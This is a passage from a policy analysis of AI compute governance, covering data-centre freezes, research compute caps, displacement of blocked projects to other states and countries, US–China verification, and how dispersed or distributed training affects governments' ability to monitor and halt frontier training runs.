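A freeze on building data centres would block future capacity but leave existing sites running. Some proposals exempt projects already under construction, so new sites could keep opening for up to two years. The Sanders bill would limit capacity sooner because it also stops half-built projects and upgrades.

Companies could also move compute from customers to research, though the effect depends on how much customer compute is available to move. The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. If it stopped serving customers, its research compute would rise by only 30%, which is about three months of growth at the industry's recent rate. A company that used 80% of its chips for customers and 20% for research could triple its research compute by moving half of the customers'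 share. That would replace about 14 months of growth.

Moving compute from customers to research costs a company revenue, so it might limit how much it moves. But as models need less compute to run, the company could serve the same customers with fewer chips and give the rest to researchers. A freeze would therefore affect frontier research last, which is nearly the opposite of what people worried about loss of control want.

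Growth in compute may slow even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it, and that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. A rule that let compute double each year would hardly slow a company growing at that rate. In the simple model with 3-fold annual gains from methods, progress would continue at 95% of its former pace.

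### Whether a lifted cap releases a jump

A limit on training runs can leave the overhang of unused improvements that Lifland warned about. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof points out that chips also keep getting cheaper during a six-month pause. When the pause ends, a developer can immediately attempt a much larger and more efficient run than before, so capabilities rise faster than they would have without the pause.

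AI capabilities do not return all the way to the old trend after a pause, so the pause still causes some delay. But safety researchers can probably do their most useful work on systems just short of dangerous ones. If AI passes through that stage during the rebound, when progress is faster, researchers have less time to study those systems than if nobody had paused. A short pause could then do harm even though it delayed AI progress overall.

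How large the jump could be depends on what the limit allows to accumulate:

| Limit | What accumulates | How soon developers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze | Mostly better chip designs and money to build | As fast as they can build, up to two years for large sites |
| Ceiling on training runs | Chips and better methods | The length of a training run, often months |
| Cap on research compute | Chips that serve customers | Days |

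Construction freezes do well in this comparison. Developers can keep adopting better methods in their existing data centres during a freeze, so few methods remain unused when it ends, and new data centres take time to build. Stockpiled chips would weaken this advantage if their owners had sites ready for them.

Forethought makes a similar point about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while both countries kept adding compute. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that began after the deal broke down would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. At the 2040 speed, an explosion that would have taken a year might take a day.

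Forethought therefore leans towards pausing hardware first and letting software advance slowly. If that proved to be a mistake, governments could allow more data centres, whereas persuading them to destroy existing ones would be very hard. Pausing software first also has advantages. More compute lets developers use large models that reason in readable words, which are easier to check than small, efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software is also easier to steal than a building full of chips.

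felipecalerof proposes a different remedy, a cap that rises gradually and stays in place throughout the dangerous stage. Capabilities then keep growing, so less pressure builds up and there is no single day on which the limit disappears. But the unused potential can still grow over time, which raises the reward for cheating and lets more developers reach the forbidden level. Carlsmith likewise favours restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, over one long pause followed by a race.

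These replies address the jump only if governments can keep adjusting the cap for years. If a legislature imposed a freeze and then repealed it in one vote, the jump would still happen.

### The memory-chip shortage

The 2026 memory chip shortage is a rough natural experiment on limited supply, since AI chips need large amounts of memory. The market researcher IDC found that locked-in supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 3 December). IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%.

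The memory shortage has mostly hurt people who buy phones and computers, because AI companies could pay more. This suggests that scarcity in a shared market affects frontier developers last. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which gives no sign that scarce memory held the company back, though it might have moved faster with more. The shortage is a poor test of a real cap, because AI companies could not get around a cap by paying more.

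Growth in AI capacity has slowed since 2024 from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, which is roughly half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If progress simply followed the industry's total compute, it should also have slowed by about half, but METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up.

But the total includes chips that serve customers, and compute for frontier training runs has been growing much faster than the total. The comparison is therefore evidence against using total capacity to measure research speed, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if research compute stopped growing.

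### What to measure

The most useful thing to measure would be how much research slows when researchers have less compute. A large developer could do this by randomly assigning similar teams different amounts of compute for several months while they worked on the same kinds of problem. If teams with half the compute produced nearly as many improvements, a research cap would achieve little. If they produced about half as many, the cap would work much as Larsen and Dean hope. The developer would have to test the improvements at full scale, because some methods that help small models don't help large ones.

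Outsiders also need to know how much recent progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to test this by measuring how far capabilities have risen at several fixed budgets of training compute, from small to large. Equal gains at every budget would mean that methods could keep advancing without larger training runs, while gains concentrated at the largest budgets would mean that a freeze also limits what better methods can deliver. The paper leaves this test for future work because it requires models trained at very different scales.

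Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish without giving away their methods:

- how fast their training efficiency is improving;
- how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI assistants;
- what share of their technical advances AI produced.

The monthly reports in SB 27 would cover some of this. A few months of reports from before a cap took effect would give regulators the baseline they need to tell whether a later slowdown came from the cap or from ideas becoming harder to find.

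## Would the building move elsewhere?

When a place restricts data centres, some of the blocked projects move to places with no restriction. A local limit lowers total compute only to the extent that projects are not built elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the reason for the limit. A town that objects to noise gets what it wants even if the whole project moves fifty miles away, but someone who fears losing control of AI benefits only from the capacity that is never built.

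Suppose developers plan to add 10 GW a year in a country, with 40% of it in one state. The state freezes construction, and 60% of its share moves. The state loses 4 GW, other places gain 2.4 GW, and the country's total falls by 1.6 GW, or 16%. In general:

fall in the total = share frozen × (1 − share that moves)

Moving also takes time, because a developer needs new land, permits and power. If every displaced project opens a year late, the country falls further behind at first:

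| Gigawatts added in total | Planned | Projects move at once | Projects move a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| After two years | 20 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| After three years | 30 | 25.2 | 22.8 |

With the delay, the shortfall is 40% after one year and 24% after three, and it slowly approaches 16%. Delay matters more when the industry is growing. If planned additions rose 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent rate, yearly additions would stay about 30% below plan, because the delayed projects arriving each year were planned for an earlier year, when additions were much smaller. But an industry growing that fast would be less than five months behind schedule. In practice, developers would soon start new projects directly in the open states, so the delay would mostly affect projects they had already planned.

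The 40% in this example is realistic. Cleanview, a market intelligence firm, estimates that about 40% of pending US capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction (Kump 2026, *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*). The 60% is invented, and the real figure is much harder to estimate.

### Between towns and states

Several organisations count the American projects that local opposition has affected. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, gives its first-quarter count in *Q1 2026*, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its second-quarter count. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites third-quarter figures from another tracker, Relae. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis,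 a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, checked projects one by one.

| Compiler | Period | Projects | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75, worth about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45, worth $68 billion | The same |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16, worth $64 billion | Cancelled after local opposition |
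| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | 3, with 2.3 GW | Likely to open late because of a local moratorium |

Relae's 16 cancellations were up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

SemiAnalysis found about 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoriums, but expected delays to only 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until the pause ended. SemiAnalysis left out a statewide permit freeze in Texas.

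Projects also run late for other reasons. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late, and that was before most of the moratoriums. None of these totals shows how many stopped projects reopened elsewhere, so the evidence for displacement between American towns comes from individual cases.

The clearest example is in Boulder City, Nevada. Kump reports that the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May 2026 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved it on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. This is almost entirely displacement, with hardly any delay. The federal approval came so soon after the vote that the developer had probably been pursuing both sites at once. Backup applications like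 this can inflate counts of blocked projects, because a tracker may record a blocked project when the country has lost no capacity.

New York's pause is a less certain case. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the affected investment at $10 billion. An opinion piece, AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), predicted that every gigawatt New York refused would go to Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas. That prediction can't be checked yet, because the pause is less than five months old and developers normally need longer than that to secure a new site. At least one developer, Stream Data Centers, still wants to build a 500 MW site in New York's Genesee County, near the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's historic homeland, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive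 Project* (2026).

Texas has since become a less obvious alternative for developers. It began an audit of its grid-connection queue in August and froze state environmental permits on 21 September. The grid operator aimed to report on 10 December, but the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. Barkin and colleagues calculate that a freeze through the end of the spring session would last about eight months in total. A developer who needs 18 months to prepare another site would do better to wait, so a short pause mostly delays building, while a long or open-ended one moves it elsewhere. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028, more than other states could easily absorb at short notice.

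Towns can also adopt restrictions when developers propose projects nearby. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached nearby towns. As more towns do this, a displaced project has fewer places to go.

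However, some local governments cannot refuse data centres. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and town rules on zoning and noise. The Bureau of Land Management is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres, covering more than 24,000 acres in six western states. CoStar News reported in March that developers already favour remote sites, partly to avoid driving up electricity costs in crowded areas, so some would have chosen this land even without restrictions elsewhere.

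### From Singapore to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, is the usual example of displacement between countries. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and has since awarded only about 280 MW in its two competitions. Johor had 1,110 MW of computing capacity running in the first half of 2026, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW more planned. These figures come from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, as reported in a Chinese business article, 虎嗅网's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield counts about 1 GW running in Singapore, though Goldman Sachs puts the figure at nearly 2 GW.

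Customers want the space. Johor added 212 MW in six months, yet only 0.7% of its capacity was empty, compared with 4.9% in Singapore. But land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity about half as much, so many operators would have preferred Johor even without a pause in Singapore. If customers had gone to Johor only because Singapore was full, Singapore should have had less empty space.

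Thailand is a rough comparison, because it is much further from Singapore than Malaysia is and less likely to take Singapore's overflow. It has 859 MW under construction, not far short of the 1,039 MW in all of Malaysia, which suggests that much of Malaysia's growth is part of a regional boom. *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats its neighbours* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar view from JPMorgan, which thinks Singapore's tighter green rules send projects to Malaysia, but that Malaysia is now more than an overflow market.

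As an upper limit, suppose that without the pause Singapore would have twice its present 1 to 2 GW. That extra 1 to 2 GW could account for nearly everything now running in Johor, but only a quarter to a half of the 4.2 GW running, under construction or planned there. Displacement may therefore have started the boom without explaining its eventual size.

The planned figure may be too high. The Malaysian utility TNB has approved 59 projects totalling 8.3 GW and connected 4.5 GW, but the sites draw just over 1 GW. Large transformers take 29 to 48 months to arrive, according to 虎嗅网, although some Chinese builders can finish a data centre in 8 to 12 months.

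Johor is now running into the problems that made Singapore cautious. Malaysia's first protests against a data centre took place there (AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to take about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, 2026). The rating agency S&P says the national boom has entered "reset mode" (Gupta, *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, 2026). If Malaysia tightens its rules, some projects may move a second time.

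### After the Dublin limits

The evidence from Dublin is much thinner. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*, a page by a company that sells market data, describes operators sending billions of dollars to new markets after meeting resistance in established ones such as Dublin. Some Irish projects did go abroad, but anyone counting them would also need to rule out that they moved simply for cheaper power.

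Data centres in Ireland kept growing under their existing contracts after the regulator tightened its criteria in 2021. Developers' continued interest in building there suggests many chose to wait. The Irish rules therefore delayed new capacity by years, but Irish figures cannot show how much of it opened in other countries.

### If the United States froze construction

A national freeze would be much harder to escape than a local one, at least at first. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027 (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*). About 34 GW of that is in 20 American states, which leaves roughly 16 GW for everywhere else. If a freeze stopped all 34 GW and 60% of it moved abroad, the rest of the world would have to more than double its construction within the year. Builders could not expand that quickly, but over several years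 they could take on much more of the displaced construction.

The result also depends on whether buildings or chips are scarcer. If buildings are scarcer, a freeze leaves some chips without a building to run in and lowers total compute. If chips are scarcer, chipmakers can sell every chip to someone with a powered building, and a freeze in one country mostly changes who buys them. Ontiveros and colleagues think chips and memory could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. That would make displacement more likely, as long as buyers abroad had sites ready and permission to import the chips.

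The Gulf states have money, gas and land, but they depend on American chip designs. Since 2023 the US government has required licences to send them the most advanced chips, so it would largely decide how much capacity moved there. If it froze construction at home but continued its current promotion of exports, the Gulf would be an obvious destination. The export ban in the Sanders bill would prevent that, so the bill would affect world compute much more than a domestic freeze alone.

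China could not simply take over the stopped projects either. Kyle Chan explains in written testimony to a House committee that American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital leave Chinese AI companies short of compute. An American freeze would remove none of these obstacles unless the government also relaxed its export controls.

China could still catch up if American AI compute stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. China would then catch up in a little over two years if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or in almost five years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. A shortage of chips makes the slower rate more plausible, though China's own chip production could improve.

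### Whether China would slow down too

Some supporters of pacing argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Lifland and colleagues give two reasons. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so they would gain less from weaker American models. The American models and algorithms they could steal would also be less advanced.

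*America First*, a Substack essay, goes further, arguing that the United States could control the pace of AI development alone because only it can produce a frontier model. On this view, China needs the American frontier to advance and could not easily overtake it.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes how much Chinese companies depend on American work. It notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Most AI companies, including American ones, also use distillation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Chinese researchers are "incredibly inventive" despite having far less computing power.

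The disagreement is about a quantity, so a simple model makes it clearer. Suppose both countries advance at the same pace and the United States leads by six months. Then American progress slows by half. China's pace depends on how much of its progress comes from American models:

| Share of China's progress from American models | China's new pace | How long the American lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
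| None | 100% of the old pace | One year |
| Half | 75% | Two years |
| All | 50% | Indefinitely |

In the middle case, China slows down but the United States still loses its lead, so both sides are partly right. Copying would also help China less as it drew closer, since a company cannot learn much from a model no better than its own. The argument from copying therefore supports well the claim that an American slowdown would give the world some extra time, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the slowdown would have no downsides.

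It is unknown how much of the improvement in Chinese models comes from copying. China's numbers of papers and researchers show that it could do the work itself, but they can't be used to trace where the improvements in a particular model came from. Cutting off access would provide better evidence. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation so that the United States keeps a large lead. If Chinese models then fell behind, copying must have mattered a great deal.

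But success would also weaken the case that American pacing slows China, because Chinese companies could no longer learn from American models. The government would slow China once by cutting off that access, and any later American slowdown would have little further effect on China.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The argument is plausible for rules on testing, which take a small part of a company's budget, but it does not apply to a construction freeze or a tight cap on research compute, which are meant to have a large effect.

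### Checking a limit in both countries

If both countries accepted a limit, neither would have to rely on guesses about copying, but each would need to know that the other was complying. That would require the chip tracking and inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a way to find smuggled chips and hidden data centres, and rules that let inspectors work without learning commercial or military secrets.

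How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what the two countries agree to limit. Satellites can find gigawatt campuses, so each side could check a halt on those from a distance. A ceiling on training runs is much harder to verify, because a 20 MW site is big enough for a frontier-scale run and many ordinary factories use that much power.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple verification methods would already be enough. Inspectors would work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. Together with digital records, this would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. The argument is strongest for sites that inspectors know about. Amodei is less sure that verification is achievable, and Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could weaken their own treaty.

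Experts also differ on where to start. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted Trump and Xi to use their September meeting to begin gaining time for safety work. The Carnegie Endowment argues for exchanging safety tests and safeguards, which would benefit both countries without requiring either to slow down. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such cooperation carries risks, but cites a promising precedent from the Cold War, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing. An AI equivalent could be quite small. Each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors, run a mixture of training and ordinary use, and see whether the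 inspectors could tell them apart.

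## Does spreading capacity out help or hinder oversight?

An inspector can check one large data centre more easily than fifty small ones, so planning policy and AI policy can conflict. People who worry about the grid often prefer smaller, dispersed sites, while many who want governments to be able to restrain AI would rather keep the chips in a few monitored places.

The conflict is less severe if the sites still belong to a few companies. If one company runs fifty data centres, a regulator can question it, audit it or order it to stop through a single head office. Monitoring becomes much harder when thousands of separate owners hold the chips and nobody has a list of them.

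### The benefits of dispersal

Smaller sites put less strain on any one part of the grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives several reasons why American utilities may prefer them. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can replace a 200 MW customer more easily than a 5 GW one. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites can also use power stations that are mostly idle, like a gas plant in Maryland that produces only 2% of its potential output in a year and has about 800 MW to spare.

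Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW system split among 23 sites beside gas plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Some of these plants probably could not spare enough power, but the sketch shows that the cost of linking the sites is not an obstacle.

Dividing a training run into separate groups of chips also makes it more resilient. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, models a run on 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails every 13 seconds. If all the chips have to work in step, the system does useful work only 40% of the time, even when it can drop broken chips and continue. With 16 groups that train semi-independently, the figure rises to 86%. But all 16 groups could be in one building,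 so this is mostly an argument for better software. Placing the groups far apart adds protection against local power cuts and floods, but the long cables between them can also fail.

Spreading capacity out might also leave less power in the hands of a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* A university or small company cannot finance a gigawatt campus, but it might be able to afford a small site or a share of one. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison project that breaks AI training into small tasks and runs them on machines across the country, for researchers without their own supercomputer.

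Finally, splitting a project across ten towns requires the consent of ten councils, so more residents have a say and one bad decision matters less. However, each council judges only the site in its own town and has little reason to ask what the ten sites can do together.

### Many sites with one owner

Large companies are already spreading out their data centres without giving up any control. Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta in October 2025 and linked it to a similar site in Wisconsin over dedicated fibre. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, it chose distant locations because of land and power, and more sites will join the network. One of its managers called it "a network of sites supporting that one job". Spreading sites out this way may help the grid, but it doesn't reduce Microsoft's share of the world's compute.

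A single owner makes the sites easier to regulate as a group, but each site is harder to understand on its own. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the network lets the company assign different kinds of AI work across its sites to keep the chips busy. An inspector in Atlanta might therefore see only part of a training run, and would need the company's network-wide records to understand it.

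Resilience also weakens local enforcement. In Google's tests, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out. If a state closed one site because of a safety concern, a training run built this way could carry on at the others. An order to the company would still stop it, so the power to halt a run has to lie with a government with authority over the company and all its sites.

### The case for keeping chips together

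*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. Barnett's plan builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Like the treaty, it would limit the size of training runs and keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres.

The plan focuses on training because that is when a developer needs a big cluster. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but it can run on only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to other countries that every copy is gone, and governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

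Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because of four trends. The first is that chips are spreading to more owners and countries. The evidence includes a criminal case over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, US approval for chip sales to ten Chinese companies, and rapid growth in the number of chips in smaller countries. Although the five largest owners hold a rising share of chips, Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If a dangerous run needs 50,000 chips, 50,000 untracked chips are a problem whether they make up 5% of the world's supply or 0.5%.

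The second trend is progress in distributed training, for which Barnett cites recent research by Google and smaller groups. The third is the race to automate AI research. The evidence includes a publication by Anthropic and a study of AI researchers' opinions. METR's later estimate that AI had helped Anthropic roughly double its pace strengthens the case. The fourth is that companies may soon build catastrophically dangerous models. This is the least certain because it relies on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a scenario.

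Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, because they could relax tracking later but could hardly recover chips that had already spread. That is a reasonable argument for keeping records of chips, which costs little. It is a weaker argument for restricting who may own them, because without a known threshold for danger it could justify refusing almost any small buyer.

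Barnett wants to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI hardware. They would instead rent computing over the internet from the companies that already own most of the hardware, and those companies would set the price and terms. Here the case for monitoring conflicts most directly with the case for spreading power. A network like Microsoft's avoids this conflict because its sites are large and easy to find.

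### What has to pass between sites

In the usual form of distributed training, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then combine the adjustments they have made to the model's parameters, so that the copies stay alike. The adjustments are roughly as large as the model itself, which gives a simple estimate of the connection a site needs:

link speed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time between exchanges

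Each time sites exchange adjustments to a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, they transfer 1.6 trillion bits. If a training step takes five seconds, exchanging after every step requires about 320 gigabits per second (Gbps). Exchanging every 500 steps, or about every 42 minutes, requires an average of 0.64 Gbps.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Google researchers showed in 2023 that waiting up to 500 steps between data exchanges reduced quality only slightly. Newer methods also let sites keep training while they exchange data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the required link speed fell from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. In its tests, models trained with the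 new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with the conventional one.

Model quality falls as training is split among more separate groups. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer a few large sites to thousands of small ones.

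Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites. In decentralised training, many participants contribute computers and no central body is in charge. (Neither is the same as decentralised expansion, which is about buildings.)

Frontier developers already train models across several data centres. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved in a single data centre.

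Projects that use ordinary internet connections are much smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest such run so far, which anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

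Epoch AI estimates that internet-based training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade.

Decentralised training is much closer to a fixed compute ceiling than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, and would already have needed approval under their treaty. At the recent growth rate, a successor would pass the ceiling within about three months. But the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would also have applied, because each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 18 to 20 H100s, and the treaty would allow the equivalent of only 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

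Kryś and colleagues also warn that a government might be unable to stop fully decentralised training, because there would be no coordinator it could order to stop. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote. Covenant-72B still relied on a validator to choose whose contributions to use, and on a commercial storage service.

### Why limits on linking chips weaken

Some proposals would prevent large training runs by limiting how many chips can work together, or how fast data can travel between groups of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments halt dangerous training runs. Regulators could introduce such limits fairly quickly by requiring slower cables or physical separation between groups of chips.

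But Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that the limits would work for long, because newer training methods need about a hundredth of the data speed that older ones did. In Google's simulation, the conventional method needed 198 Gbps between sites and the newer one needed 0.84. A cap of 10 Gbps would have ruled out the first but would hardly affect the second. To restore the original effect, a regulator would have to set the cap below the speed of a fast home broadband connection. A data centre could not serve many customers over a link that slow, so the rule would stop ordinary business along with training.

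*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. The paper takes the objection seriously and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs if distributed training keeps improving.

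Kryś and colleagues partly answer Mueller by pointing out that the new methods change where the chips can be, but a training run still needs at least as many of them. A government that knows who has large numbers of advanced chips does not need to control every computer or cable. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise want limits on links only in combination with ways to track total compute. This answer to Mueller holds only while dangerous models need a lot of chips, and better algorithms are steadily reducing that number.

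### Four sites of 49 MW

Size thresholds in planning law can unintentionally encourage dispersal. Suppose a state takes a year to review every data centre of 50 MW or more. A company that wants 196 MW can wait a year to build one site, or start at once on four sites of 49 MW. At the profit assumed earlier for the invented campus, $4 million a month for each 100 MW, a year's delay would cost about $94 million. That could easily exceed the cost of the extra land, cooling and grid connections that small sites need, at least for the first few years.

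The state would then have the same 196 MW without any review. If the company linked the four sites, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days, while one site alone would take six weeks.

Legislators can respond by counting commonly owned sites together. American air-permit rules already treat neighbouring plants as a single source of pollution if they are under common control and in the same type of industry. The Sanders bill goes further, since its phrase "otherwise connected" might even cover a fibre link like the one between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

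What a rule should add together depends on its purpose:

| Purpose of the rule | What to add together | Result for the four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Limit noise and loss of land | Neighbouring sites, whoever owns them | 49 MW each, if they are in different towns |
| Protect the grid | Sites on the same part of the grid, whoever owns them | 196 MW if they share a substation |
| Limit corporate power | All sites that one company owns | 196 MW |
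| Monitor AI development | All sites that one company uses, including rented ones | 196 MW |

Four sites in four towns may be better than one big campus for noise, and the state has no reason to treat them as a single site when regulating it. When overseeing AI, however, counting capacity by owner is often the wrong approach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, uses Microsoft's linked sites, so a count by owner would attribute that capacity to Microsoft alone.

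Common-ownership rules can also cover companies they aren't meant for. A retailer with forty server rooms of 2 MW each has 80 MW in total but no plans to train a frontier model. A minimum size of 5 MW per site would exclude it. Developers could then try to keep each site below 5 MW, but reaching 196 MW would take 40 sites of 4.9 MW, each with its own land purchase and grid connection, and few companies would do that to avoid a one-year review.

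### Forms of dispersal that inspectors can monitor

The number of sites matters much less than whether a government knows about them. To see how the work grows, suppose inspectors visit every site four times a year and one team can make 50 visits a year. For 10 GW of capacity:

| Average size of site | Number of sites | Inspection teams |
|---|---|---|
| 435 MW, as in Epoch AI's sketch | 23 | 2 |
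| 50 MW | 200 | 16 |
| 1 MW | 10,000 | 800 |
| 28 kilowatts (16 H100s with cooling) | About 360,000 | About 29,000 |

Splitting 10 GW into 50 MW sites would make inspection eight times as much work as in Epoch AI's sketch, but the 16 inspection teams needed would still be affordable. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost far less than the fibre in that sketch. Regular visits become impractical at some site size between 50 MW and 1 MW, so most of the sites planners want are large enough to monitor.

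Inspectors would also need a shared register, because visits to separate sites might not reveal that they were all working on the same model. The register could list each site's owner, its main users, the number and type of its chips, and any dedicated links to other sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two sets of records that would help fill it, one covering the chips that manufacturers make and sell and the other tracking each high-performance chip as it changes hands or moves. Barnett suggests that new chips should have to confirm their location before they will work, which would make an unregistered move harder to hide.

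With such a register, dispersed capacity is easiest to monitor when one owner runs a network of large sites, but this arrangement does not reduce corporate power. Monitoring many owners with medium-sized sites would also be manageable if they all had to follow the same reporting rules. A university cluster could then stay independent and still be monitored.

Compute could also have many owners but sit in a few places. Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of contributors and locations, and they found no example of several parties contributing compute in one place. Shared buildings are common in the wider data-centre industry, though, and Singapore is putting four operators on one island. This arrangement would suit people who worry about both corporate power and loss of control, because small owners could keep their own chips where inspectors could see them. It would do little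 to relieve the grid, which would still have to supply a large load in one area.

Governments could not monitor training spread across thousands of small, unregistered clusters. Training a large model this way is currently slow and inefficient. If it improves, governments will have to register smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including those run by hobbyists and ordinary offices. Few planning authorities are asking for dispersal on that scale, since a 50 MW site is small enough to provide most of the grid benefits they want.

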